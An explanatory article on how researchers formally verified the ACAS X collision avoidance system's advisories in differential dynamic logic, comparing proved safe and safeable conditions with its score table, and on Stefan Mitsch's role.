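# Stefan Mitsch and the formal verification of the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system

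## ACAS X, the logic used to check it, and Mitsch's part

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to the pilot when a mid-air collision threatens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created it as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft have carried for decades. TCAS uses geometric rules about flight paths, whereas ACAS X uses a very large table of scores, computed in advance by an optimization program, to choose its advice.

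Starting in 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory proved mathematically when each piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with the table. They found billions of mismatches, many of them harmless. Stefan Mitsch, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, helped build the software that checks proofs of this kind and co-wrote the longest of the three papers on the comparison.

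### What ACAS X does

The FAA started TCAS in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. The system prevented many more, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. Busier airspace and the arrival of unmanned aircraft then led the FAA to order a complete redesign, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) recount in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

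The aircraft that carries ACAS X is called the ownship, and the aircraft it may hit is called the intruder. ACAS X is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. An NMAC happens when the intruder enters an imaginary hockey puck, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft thick, centred on the ownship.

Each ACAS X advisory sets a minimum or maximum vertical speed for the ownship, and none calls for a turn. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min" sets a minimum of 1,500 ft/min upwards, while "do not climb" sets a maximum of zero, so a pilot already in level flight need only stay level. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) lists sixteen such advisories. Four of them only strengthen an earlier advisory, up to a climb or descent of 2,500 ft/min. A further output, "clear of conflict"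 (COC), means that the pilot need do nothing.

The system has to interrupt pilots as little as possible, or they will not accept it, but this conflicts with safety. The designers assume that a pilot starts to comply within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more. A pilot in level flight who does only this much when told to "climb at 1,500 ft/min" needs about ten and a half seconds to gain the first 100 ft. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 1,000 knots cover seven nautical miles in about 25 seconds. Useful advice therefore has to come early, before anyone can tell whether the aircraft would have passed safely without it.

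In 2015 the researchers expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. By December 2025 there was a published industry standard for ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary manned aircraft, and an FAA equipment order that referred to it, but guidance on approving installations was not due until January 2027 (FAA, 2025). Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, that nobody had yet sought approval under the first version of that order. According to The Air Current, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory only after the fatal collision near Washington in January 2025.

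### How optimization produces the table

The table comes from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards or penalties. Here a state records how far apart the aircraft are, how fast they are moving, and which advisory the pilot last received. The actions are the advisories and COC. The probabilities are estimates of how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. There is a large penalty for an NMAC and a small one for an alert.

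In the usual notation, the score Q of taking action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward or penalty. The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, weighted by its probability P, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available then. A score is therefore the immediate reward or penalty plus the average score of what follows, provided that the system acts as well as it can from then on. Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from the scores of later situations to those of earlier ones. Increasing the penalty for alerts relative to the other penalty makes warnings fewer and later.

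A computer can store scores for only finitely many states, which the designers laid out as a grid. In run 13, the version of the table that the researchers examined most fully, the grid has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 horizontal distances, 187 relative horizontal speeds, 37 angles of approach and 33 values for the previous advisory and the pilot's response to it. This makes 648,591,384,375 grid points. They are unevenly spaced, with altitude steps of 50 ft when the aircraft are nearly level with each other and 4,000 ft at the far ends of the range.

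Real encounters almost always fall between grid points, so ACAS X averages the scores at the surrounding points, giving more weight to the nearer ones (multilinear interpolation), and picks the action with the best average. Additional scores computed in flight can change this choice to account for factors outside the MDP, such as how close the aircraft is to the ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft.

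### Why testing and direct proof both fall short

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by coverage, such as whether they exercise every path through the program. Jeannin and colleagues call this "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, whose crucial decisions depend on interpolated numbers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that "climb" scores 0 and "descend" scores −10 at one grid point, that the two scores are swapped at the next, and that "do not climb" scores −3 at both. Halfway between, "climb" and "descend" average −5 each, so "do not climb" scores highest. Testing every grid point would miss this result, because "do not climb" isn't the best action at either point.

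Simulation has a related weakness, because it tests only a finite sample of a continuous space of encounters. Other groups ran ACAS X through large numbers of simulated encounters, some taken from recorded flights, and these runs capture detail that no proof in this field attempts. The table's optimality does not help much here either, since the MDP minimizes an average penalty under estimated probabilities. An optimal table can still give bad advice in an encounter to which the model assigns a low probability.

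The table at the core of the system divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 interpolation regions, far too many for present methods to model the entire table mathematically and prove that no NMAC ever follows. That claim is also false, because two aircraft can be head-on at the same altitude and too close for any flyable advisory to keep them apart.

The researchers therefore kept the table out of the proof, so the proof still holds when the FAA issues a new table. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which following that advisory prevents an NMAC, and only then looked up what the table recommends in that region.

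### Hybrid systems and the formula p → [α]q

In an encounter, advisories switch at separate moments while positions and speeds change continuously. A model that combines the two is a hybrid system. The team wrote theirs in differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, the last author on all three ACAS X papers, set out in 2008. A safety claim in dL has the form

p → [α]q

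This formula means "if p is true at the start, then q is true after every possible run of α." p and q are conditions on quantities such as distance and speed, and α is a short program that may include differential equations. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

For ACAS X, q is the absence of an NMAC: either the horizontal distance r exceeds 500 ft or the height difference h exceeds 100 ft. The condition p places the intruder, at the start, in the safe region of the first advisory. The program α is a loop. In each round ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or switches to another that passes the safety condition, the pilot picks an acceleration a, and the aircraft move. In the simplest version, with the aircraft flying head-on, three differential equations describe the motion:

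r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

The prime marks a rate of change. The distance r shrinks at the closing speed r_v. The intruder's height above the ownship, h, falls at v, the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and v changes at the rate a. A side condition restricts the runs to those in which the pilot follows the advisory. Until the ownship reaches the advised vertical speed, it must accelerate towards that speed at no less than the assumed minimum.

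The claim is strong mainly because it covers every run of the model. The pilot may climb harder than advised, ACAS X may change its advisory any number of times within the rules, and the motion may stop at any instant, so q has to hold throughout the encounter. However, a model that can get stuck has fewer runs, which can make the claim easier to prove even though the system is no safer. The team guarded against this by always allowing ACAS X to keep the current advisory.

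### What a checked proof guarantees

The theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X check dL proofs by computer. In KeYmaera X, only a small core of the program can mark something as proved, which limits how much code a user has to trust. WPI's *KeYmaera X Verification* describes how Rose Bohrer and collaborators checked the soundness of the theory behind the prover in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq. A dL proof ends in statements of pure real-number arithmetic. For the ACAS X proofs, the researchers passed these statements to the commercial program Mathematica, which remains the one outside dependency. The arithmetic had up to 18 variables, and most of the researchers' work went into simplifying it.

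A finished proof establishes the formula for α exactly as written, over the whole continuous range of positions and speeds. Because quantities such as the pilot's delay remain symbols in the proof, anyone who thinks five seconds is too optimistic can substitute a larger number without redoing it.

The world described in α is simplified. In the team's models, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, both horizontally and vertically. The ownship does not turn, ACAS X has exact positions and speeds, and the pilot complies on time. Jeannin and colleagues justify the straight lines by noting that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That is fair, but an intruder with its own collision avoidance system may well start to climb or descend at the critical moment. The controller in α is also idealized because it issues only advisories that pass the safety condition. The real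 table is not restricted in this way, so the theorem establishes nothing about ACAS X until someone compares the table with that condition.

Mitsch (2018) described this limit on all such work in the abstract of a conference talk, *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*. He wrote that any model "necessarily deviates from the real world" and that if the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off".

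### Mitsch's part

Mitsch worked in another area of computer science before he turned to aircraft. His doctoral thesis at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, was on predicting how situations develop in systems of moving objects. He first visited Carnegie Mellon in 2011 and returned as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal, Yanni Kouskoulas, Ryan Gardner, Aurora Schmidt, Erik Zawadzki and Platzer presented the first ACAS X paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, at the TACAS conference in April 2015. The same seven wrote the overview for the EMSOFT conference later that year. Mitsch is not an author of either paper, but in both they thank him and Jan-David Quesel for their support of the KeYmaera tool.

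In August 2015 Mitsch, Nathan Fulton, Quesel, Marcus Völp and Platzer published the prover KeYmaera X. The extended journal version of the ACAS X work appeared online in October 2016 and in print in 2017. It uses KeYmaera X and also covers advisories that a later advisory can still correct. Mitsch is the sixth of its seven authors, and Zawadzki is no longer among them.

The documents support calling Mitsch a co-developer of the KeYmaera X prover and a co-author of the journal paper, but nothing more specific. He may have moved the proofs to KeYmaera X, but Jeannin and colleagues do not say who did what, and they do not credit him individually with any theorem. Mitsch lists work on KeYmaera X in early 2015 under a National Science Foundation award, and the ACAS X researchers credit the same award for their underlying verification technology. His list of projects includes nothing under the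 FAA contract that paid for the ACAS X research itself.

Mitsch's name is more prominent in later work, including papers on intruders that manoeuvre and on neural-network controllers. He stayed at Carnegie Mellon until 2023 and has been an associate professor at DePaul University in Chicago since September of that year. His home page, *Stefan Mitsch*, says he seeks "rigorous guarantees about software execution and the correctness of machine learning components". His research group, the ProVE-Lab, works on theorem proving, on monitors that check a system while it runs, and on safe learning. In one project, with funding from NVIDIA for 2025 and 2026, large language models suggest proof steps and a theorem prover checks them.

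## The 2015 check: is an advisory safe if followed for good?

In 2015 the researchers examined whether an NMAC could still happen if the pilot kept following an advisory and ACAS X never corrected it. For every advisory, they derived the safe region by geometry, proved it correct in KeYmaera, and compared it with the table's advice at the grid points.

### The safe region of a climb advisory

A pilot told to "climb at 1,500 ft/min", which is 25 ft/s, may obey by climbing much faster than that, so the advisory allows infinitely many paths. Jeannin and colleagues handle them all by tracing only the least compliant one. On this path the ownship accelerates upwards at g/4, the assumed minimum, until it reaches 25 ft/s and then holds that rate, which gives a parabola followed by a straight line. Any other pilot who obeys is at or above this path at every moment.

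Write v for the ownship's vertical speed at the start, u for the advised speed and a_min for g/4, with both speeds relative to the intruder. After t seconds on the least compliant path, the ownship has gained a height of

v·t + ½·a_min·t²  while t < (u − v)/a_min

u·t − (u − v)²/(2·a_min)  from then on

The subtracted term is the height lost because the climb starts gradually. It is about 39 ft if both aircraft begin in level flight. If the ownship is already climbing faster than advised, the least compliant pilot slows to the advised rate at once, so the path is a straight line from the start.

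If the NMAC zone moves along this path, an intruder that always stays beside or below the zone is safe, because a pilot who climbs harder only moves the zone further up. An intruder above the path is not guaranteed to be safe, however high it is, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb.

Suppose an intruder in level flight is 4,000 ft ahead and closing at 200 ft/s. It comes within 500 ft horizontally after 17.5 seconds. By then the ownship has gained at least 25 × 17.5 − 39 ≈ 399 ft, so the underside of the zone is at 299 ft and still rising. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts less than about 299 ft above the ownship. For advisories that set a maximum vertical speed, such as "do not climb", the researchers reverse the construction. They trace the highest path that obeys the advisory, and the intruder has to stay beside or above the zone.

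### The dL model, line by line

Lightly simplified, the formula that the researchers proved is

```
1   r_p ≥ 0, h_p > 0, r_v ≥ 0, a_min > 0, w = ±1, Safe(w, u)  →
2   [ ( ( ?true  ∪  (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := ∗; ?Safe(w, u) );
3       a := ∗; { r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·u or w·a ≥ a_min }
4     )∗ ]  ( |r| > r_p  or  |h| > h_p )
```

Line 1 contains the starting assumptions. The radius r_p and half-height h_p of the NMAC zone are 500 ft and 100 ft in ACAS X, but they remain symbols in the proof. The variable w is the direction of the advisory, +1 for a minimum vertical speed and −1 for a maximum. Safe(w, u) means that the intruder is in the safe region of the advisory with direction w and speed u.

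Line 2 describes what ACAS X does. The sign ∪ marks a free choice between two branches. In one, the test ?true always succeeds, so ACAS X keeps its current advisory. In the other, ACAS X picks a direction and then any vertical speed (u := ∗). The test ?Safe(w, u) then discards every run in which the new advisory fails the condition. The proof therefore covers far more than the sixteen real advisories, and it would still hold if new ones of the same kind were added.

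Line 3 contains the pilot's choice of acceleration and the equations of motion. The condition after the "&" is that the pilot obeys the advisory. Multiplying by w lets one inequality cover both directions, because w·v ≥ w·u becomes v ≤ u when w is −1. The star in line 4 makes lines 2 and 3 a loop, and the formula ends with the condition that no NMAC occurs.

To see why the formula is true, suppose that the intruder is clear of the zone all along the least compliant path of a climb advisory. After the ownship has followed the advisory for some seconds, it is at least as high as that path would have put it, and climbing at least as fast. The least compliant path from its new position is then never below the old one, so the intruder is clear of the zone along the new path too. The safety condition therefore still holds after every round in which the advisory stays the same, and any new advisory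 has to pass the test itself.

Under the theorem, an advisory that meets the condition is safe in the model, but one that fails it does not necessarily lead to a collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give the example of an intruder well above the ownship, exactly 500 ft away horizontally and moving away. A climb advisory fails the condition here, although the ownship would need infinite acceleration to cause an NMAC.

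### Pilot delay and encounters that are not head-on

In the model above, the pilot reacts instantly. A second version adds a delay, during which the pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit. After a climb advisory, the worst case is accelerating downwards at that limit for the whole delay, so the researchers added a downward parabola before the original path. With a three-second delay and a limit of g/3, the ownship in the illustration above is 48 ft lower and descending at 32 ft/s when it starts to comply. The intruder is then safe only if it starts less than about 11 ft above the ownship, compared with 299 ft without the delay.

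The same version covers "clear of conflict" (COC). ACAS X can issue an advisory every second, so COC is safe if some advisory would still be safe when issued one second later. In the model, this is an advisory with an extra second of delay.

Most encounters aren't head-on, but if neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, the intruder moves past the ownship along a straight line. A vertical plane through that line cuts the hockey puck in a rectangle. If the line passes the ownship at a distance of n feet, the rectangle extends √(500² − n²) ft to either side of its centre, which is 400 ft when n is 300. If n exceeds 500, no NMAC can occur. Every straight-line encounter in three dimensions is therefore equivalent to a head-on encounter in two, with a narrower zone, but this no longer holds if either aircraft turns. The researchers also proved the equivalence in KeYmaera.

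### Two formulas for one region

So far the safety condition has begun with "at every time t", a universal quantifier. This form follows the geometry closely and is convenient in proofs, but it is poorly suited to checking billions of grid points, because a computer would first have to eliminate the quantifier, which is slow.

The researchers therefore wrote a second formula without quantifiers, by tracing the border that the moving zone sweeps out. For a climb advisory and a distant intruder, the border gives

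h < (u/r_v)·(r − 500) − (u − v)²/(2·a_min) − 100

This is the general form of the 299 ft calculation. The whole formula has six such pieces, each with a range of distances and a limit on height. For example, if the ownship starts out descending, the zone's rear lower corner traces the border on the way down, its flat underside forms the border at the lowest point, and its front lower corner traces the border on the way up. Checking a grid point then takes only some arithmetic, without simulating the flight.

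In theory, a program could have derived the quantifier-free formula from the quantified one, but Jeannin and colleagues report that existing algorithms would take unreasonably long. Instead, they proved the safety theorem for the quantified formula and separately proved that the two formulas are equivalent. They had first tried to prove the theorem directly for the quantifier-free formula, but found that much harder.

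That equivalence depends on conditions such as a_min > 0 and w = ±1. The usual dL rule for replacing a formula inside a program with an equivalent one requires an unconditional equivalence, so the researchers had to transfer the safety theorem to the quantifier-free formula by hand, using more than 200 proof commands.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use this step to try out a general method for changing a model without redoing its proof. Their logic extends dL with statements of the form α ≤ β, meaning that β can reach every state α can reach, so if β is safe, α is too. Here β is the ACAS X model with the quantified test in line 2, and α is the same model with the quantifier-free test.

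With this method, the user only has to show that the attached conditions hold where the test appears in the program. They hold there because the constants never change and line 2 sets w to −1 or 1 just before the test. The proof shrinks to 16 commands. Prebet and Platzer make a model like this one much easier to revise, but they establish nothing new about the safety of ACAS X.

### What the comparison with the table found

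When the table's advisory fails the proved condition at a grid point, the point is a counterexample if another available advisory meets the condition. If none does, the point is an unresolvable state.

The researchers began with run 12 of the table, from July 2014, and limited the check to head-on encounters with no earlier advisory and a pilot who reacts at once. They combined 80 distances, 10 closing speeds, 33 relative altitudes and 13 vertical speeds for each aircraft, which makes 4,461,600 states. The table's advice failed the condition in 44,306 of them. That is about 1%, although Jeannin and colleagues report 1.2%. Nearly three quarters of the failures, 32,782, were counterexamples, where a better advisory was available, and the other 11,524 were unresolvable.

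For run 13, Jeannin and colleagues checked all of the roughly 649 billion grid points, including those where the table gives COC. They left out only a recently added advisory for encounters with several intruders.

| Pilot's reaction (run 13) | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.64 billion (2.4%) | 632.95 billion (97.6%) |
| After 3 seconds | 15.16 billion (2.3%) | 633.43 billion (97.7%) |

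The other 97.7% of points include those where every advisory fails, so they are not all safe. The 2.3% figure also doesn't measure how often ACAS X would give bad advice in flight, because the count treats all grid points alike, however rarely aircraft reach them, and the designers placed the points more densely where danger is greater. The three-second delay is also shorter than the five seconds the designers allow for a first advisory.

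A slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples, partly because a delay can make every alternative advisory fail too, in which case the state counts as unresolvable instead of as a counterexample.

Some of the published counterexamples are much more worrying than others. In one, the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft higher, descending at 3,000 ft/min and closing at 20 ft/s, and the table gives COC. If the ownship accelerates upwards for one second before an order to descend arrives, the intruder barely enters the NMAC zone about half a minute later, 484 ft away horizontally and 99.84 ft vertically, which is about two inches inside the vertical limit.

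In another counterexample, the ownship climbs at 10,000 ft/min while the aircraft close at about 1,390 knots. The researchers' range for typical encounters stops at 5,000 ft/min and 1,000 knots. A third depends on the pilot responding to a "do not climb" advisory by first climbing harder for three seconds. All three violate the condition, but they rely heavily on worst-case assumptions.

### A "do not climb" that creates the danger

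Other counterexamples do not depend on unusual pilot behavior. In one from run 12, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead, closing head-on at 200 ft/s. It is 600 ft above the ownship and descending at 25 ft/s, while the ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s. The aircraft will reach the same altitude after about ten seconds, when they will still be about 1,900 ft apart horizontally.

The aircraft pass each other after 20 seconds. Without any advice, the ownship has climbed 660 ft by then and the intruder has come down to 600 − 500 = 100 ft above the ownship's starting altitude, so they pass 560 ft apart.

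The table's advice here is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at g/4, about 8 ft/s², needs about four seconds and gains 33²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 68 ft. Without the advisory, the two aircraft would have missed each other comfortably. The intruder still comes down to 100 ft, so they now pass about 32 ft apart vertically, well inside the NMAC limit.

The advisory "Climb at 1,500 ft/min" would have met the proved condition. Even if the pilot immediately reduced the climb to that rate, the ownship would be 275 ft above the intruder when they came within 500 ft horizontally, and the vertical gap would be growing.

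Jeannin and colleagues found a very similar case in run 13. The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, closing at 180 ft/s. It is descending at 50 ft/s while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they pass about 1,020 ft apart after 22 seconds, but if the pilot obeys "do not climb", they pass about 67 ft apart. This time the researchers report a cause, which is mainly that the table poorly estimates when the aircraft will meet horizontally.

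Such an error could produce this advice because the two aircraft would be at the same altitude after 12 seconds. If they also met horizontally at that moment, levelling off would prevent a collision by separating them by about 445 ft. "Do not climb" would then be good advice, although it is bad advice if they meet after 22 seconds.

Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers were improving the timing estimates because of this counterexample. This is the best evidence that the check affected the design, but it is not conclusive. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the developers had already found the run 12 case independently, by simulation, and were correcting it in a later version. The two cases are so alike that the developers may well have known about the timing problem before the proofs revealed it.

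The proofs' clearest advantage over simulation is coverage, since the researchers could check every grid point against a condition that accounts for all pilots who follow the advisory, while a simulation covers one flight at a time. These examples don't show that proof finds faults that simulation misses. The researchers also turned counterexamples into new test encounters for simulation, where ACAS X could issue further advisories as the aircraft drew closer.

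## The 2017 check: can an unsafe advisory still be corrected?

When the ACAS X designers saw the researchers' first results, they objected that many of the counterexamples were false alarms. By design, ACAS X usually gives COC or a mild advisory such as "do not climb" while two converging aircraft are still far apart, and it orders a climb or descent only if the danger persists. The mild advisory may keep the aircraft apart for only a few seconds, so it fails a condition that assumes no further advisory will follow, even if a later one would prevent a collision.

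Simulation partly supported the designers, since ACAS X resolved many of the 2015 counterexamples by issuing further advisories. But in the first ACAS X paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had already acknowledged that the system might strengthen or reverse its advice, and argued that the first advisory still had to be sound because later changes are undesirable. An order to descend that changes to an order to climb may confuse a pilot under stress.

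In the journal paper, Mitsch and his colleagues answer the objection with a weaker requirement, that an advisory be safeable, meaning that it is safe or that later advisories can still make it safe. They aim to find points of no return, where the table gives an advisory that no later one is guaranteed to correct, although a different advisory would have been safeable.

### Building the safeable condition

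For a climb advisory, the 2015 condition needed only the ownship's lowest possible path. If ACAS X may later reverse the advisory to a descent, the highest path matters too, because a descent would start from the worst position on that path. The researchers therefore added upper limits on the pilot's climb, typically g/2 for acceleration and 10,000 ft/min for vertical speed. If the ownship is already climbing faster than that, they assume only that the pilot does not increase the climb rate.

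Both paths stop after ε seconds, when the pilot begins to follow the next advisory. With v for the current vertical speed, u for the advised one and a_min for the minimum acceleration, as before, the lowest point that the ownship can have reached is

h_low = u·ε − (u − v)²/(2·a_min)  if it has had time to reach u

h_low = v·ε + ½·a_min·ε²  if it has not

Its vertical speed there is u in the first case and v + a_min·ε in the second. The same formulas give the highest point, with the upper limits in place of u and a_min.

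From the lowest point, the researchers apply the strongest climb that ACAS X can order, and from the highest point the strongest descent. They treat this second advisory as one that the pilot follows for good, so they can reuse the 2015 formula with new starting values. For the climb, the intruder is now r − r_v·ε away and h − h_low above the ownship. The original advisory is safeable if at least one of these holds:

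- The intruder stays beside or below the NMAC zone along the lowest path until ε, and then along the path of the strongest climb.
- The intruder stays beside or above the zone along the highest path until ε, and then along the path of the strongest descent.

Checking the extremes is enough for the same reason as in 2015. A climb that clears the intruder from the lowest point also clears it from every higher point, and the reverse holds for a descent from the highest point.

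The "do not climb" advisory from run 12 led to an NMAC if the pilot levelled off for good. Suppose instead that the pilot obeys it for one second and then has to descend at 2,500 ft/min. After that second the ownship has gained 29 ft and is still climbing at 25 ft/s. If it then accelerates downwards at g/3, the acceleration the designers assume for a strengthened advisory, it is about 610 ft below the intruder when the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally.

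"Do not climb" is therefore safeable here, and the case is no longer on the list. It is still poor advice, since the aircraft would have passed safely if ACAS X had issued no advisory. The safeable condition treats a danger that ACAS X created the same as one it detected, as long as a later advisory can still prevent a collision.

### The theorem and what it leaves open

Lightly simplified, the program in the new dL formula is

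```
1   [ ( (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := ∗; u_max := ∗; ?Safeable(w, u, u_max); t := 0;
2       ( a := ∗; { r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε and the pilot obeys both limits } )∗
3     )∗ ]  ( |r| > r_p  or  |h| > h_p )
```

Line 1 no longer lets ACAS X simply keep the current advisory. A clock t starts with each advisory, and ACAS X must choose again by the time t reaches ε. It may choose the same advisory if that still passes the test. The inner loop in line 2 lets the pilot change acceleration between choices. The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that if the encounter starts in a safeable state, no run of this program contains an NMAC. As in 2015, they also proved that the condition is equivalent to a quantifier-free version.

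The theorem does not establish that the program can always continue. Without the option of keeping the current advisory, a run gets stuck if no advisory passes the test in line 1. Jeannin and colleagues state that a safeable advisory will always be available, but add that they "do not formally prove that last fact yet".

It is very likely true, because the researchers built the condition so that either the strongest climb or the strongest descent is safe at time ε, and a safe advisory is also safeable. A more practical gap is that the pilot in the program above responds at once, and the journal paper has no separate theorem that combines safeable advisories with a delay. The test of the table does include delays of up to five seconds.

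### The second test of run 13

The researchers compared run 13 with both conditions, varying the pilot's reaction times and acceleration limits. The pilot began following the first advisory after δ seconds and the second after ε seconds. Before responding, the pilot could accelerate up or down within a limit that ranged from almost zero to g/2. While complying, the pilot could exceed the minimum acceleration by up to half that limit. Testing all 16 combinations of four timing settings and four acceleration limits took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

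Under the safe condition, the researchers found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the combination. Under the safeable condition they found between 31.6 and 898.7 million:

| Limit on acceleration before responding | δ = 0 s, ε = 1 s | δ = 1 s, ε = 2 s | δ = 3 s, ε = 5 s | δ = 5 s, ε = 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 266.3 million | 99.7 million | 39.2 million | 31.6 million |
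| g/6 | 310.0 million | 117.2 million | 101.4 million | 164.9 million |
| g/3 | 353.2 million | 138.6 million | 277.7 million | 544.7 million |
| g/2 | 398.9 million | 163.6 million | 668.8 million | 898.7 million |

The designers were largely right, then. Allowing for corrections cut the number of counterexamples by a factor of between 17 and about 470.

The safe check covered only the roughly 196 billion grid points at which COC was the previous output, and its counterexamples make up 7.5% to 7.9% of those points. Jeannin and colleagues mention no such restriction for the safeable check. If that check covered all 648.6 billion points, its counterexamples make up between 0.005% and 0.14% of them. The 2.3% from the 2015 overview is a share of all 648.6 billion points, so it is not comparable with the 7.5%.

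Giving the pilot more freedom produces more counterexamples in every column. With longer delays, the count keeps falling only in the first row; in the others it falls and then rises again, although Jeannin and colleagues write that longer delays tend to produce fewer counterexamples. A pilot who accelerates the wrong way at g/2 for five seconds moves about 200 ft and picks up nearly 5,000 ft/min before starting to comply. The researchers concede that this may be unrealistic, so the figure of 898.7 million reflects the assumed pilot behavior as much as the table, while the 31.6 million counterexamples in the first row are harder to dismiss.

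At another 11.0 to 14.2 billion points, no available advisory met the safeable condition. Many of these points do not reflect a flaw in the table. The grid spacing suggests that the aircraft are already within NMAC range of each other at about 7.8 billion of the 648.6 billion points.

### A "maintain descent" with no way back

In one safeable counterexample, the intruder is 1,500 ft away, closing at 90 ft/s, and 300 ft above the ownship. The intruder is descending at 50 ft/s and the ownship at 33.3 ft/s. Their paths are about 15 degrees off head-on, so they would pass 388 ft apart horizontally. At this slow closing speed, they stay within 500 ft horizontally for seven seconds, from about 12.6 to 19.6 seconds after the start. If neither aircraft maneuvers, the intruder descends through the ownship's altitude at 18 seconds, resulting in an NMAC.

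The table's advice is "maintain descent", which requires the pilot to keep descending at the current rate or faster. The pilot starts to comply after five seconds and can respond to a second advisory after seven.

Strengthening the advisory does not help for long. The fastest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, or 41.7 ft/s, and the intruder is descending faster. The ownship is about 133 ft below the intruder when they come within 500 ft horizontally, but the vertical gap shrinks by 8 ft every second and falls below 100 ft about four seconds later, while the aircraft are still within 500 ft horizontally.

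A reversal after seven seconds comes too late. A pilot who has obeyed "maintain descent" by accelerating downwards at g/4 is by then descending at 49 ft/s. Even if the pilot then accelerates upwards at g/3, the ownship is only about 28 ft below the intruder when the horizontal conflict begins.

"Climb at 1,500 ft/min" would have worked, because the intruder would have passed through the ownship's altitude early and the ownship would have been about 140 ft above it, and climbing, when the aircraft came within 500 ft. "Do not descend" would have been safeable but not safe. A pilot who only levelled off would have been about 94 ft above the intruder at that moment, 6 ft less than required. If ACAS X had followed up with its strongest climb advisory at seven seconds, the gap would have been about 180 ft.

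This counterexample depends on how the intruder flies, but not on a reckless pilot, because the researchers allowed almost no acceleration before the response. Jeannin and colleagues point out that in some cases an aircraft with a high vertical speed is more likely to level off than to continue. If this intruder levels off at the altitude where the ownship started, a pilot who obeys "climb at 1,500 ft/min" climbs back to within about 13 ft of it vertically, while a pilot who maintains the descent stays well clear. The optimization takes such probabilities into account, so "maintain descent" may have been a reasonable choice even though it is an error under the straight-line model.

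### How much a counterexample proves

Like the 2015 condition, the safeable condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a counterexample is not necessarily dangerous. To pass, an advisory needs one follow-up, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent, that works for every path the pilot might take before then. The real system chooses its follow-up later, after the pilot has flown part of the path. It could order a climb if the ownship has ended up high and a descent if it has ended up low, which could prevent a collision in some encounters that fail the condition.

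The model's other simplifications, such as assuming perfect position data, could hide faults as well as produce false alarms. Mitsch and two co-authors later relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021). The comparison covered only one intruder and left out the scores that ACAS X computes in flight. According to the 2015 overview by Jeannin and colleagues, including these would have made an already large calculation several orders of magnitude larger. An in-flight score could replace a bad advisory from the table with a good one, or the reverse.

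The best evidence that such counterexamples can reveal real faults comes from a follow-up on a later prototype. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) used a new safeable condition for encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X. They examined 589,560 states and found 29,295 counterexamples. They then ran these through full simulations of ACAS X, and 3,301 (about 11%) ended in an NMAC.

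All 3,301 had closing speeds between 10 and 200 ft/s, much like the "maintain descent" case. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the designers had misjudged how long two aircraft can remain horizontally close, and reported that the designers were correcting this for the final system. Roughly nine in ten of the counterexamples did not lead to an NMAC in simulation, but the rest had a common cause.

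### Between the grid points

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table "but not a verification", because they checked only the grid points, not the interpolated scores between them.

In 2015 the researchers planned to close this gap by checking the grid cell by cell, where a cell is the block of situations between neighbouring points. If the same advisory scores best at every corner of a cell, it also scores best everywhere inside, because the scores inside are averages of the corner scores. Jeannin and colleagues held that checking the corners is then sufficient. This also requires that the safe region has no dent inside the cell, which is not obvious for a region with curved borders.

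Cells whose corners give different results are harder to check. The researchers proposed to flag such a cell if an advisory is best in one part and unsafe in another, even if those parts might not overlap. They would then sample the flagged cell more densely or split it into smaller ones. To clear a cell, they would have to prove that no unsafe advisory can score best anywhere in it, and they had a method for turning this into a series of simple optimization problems.

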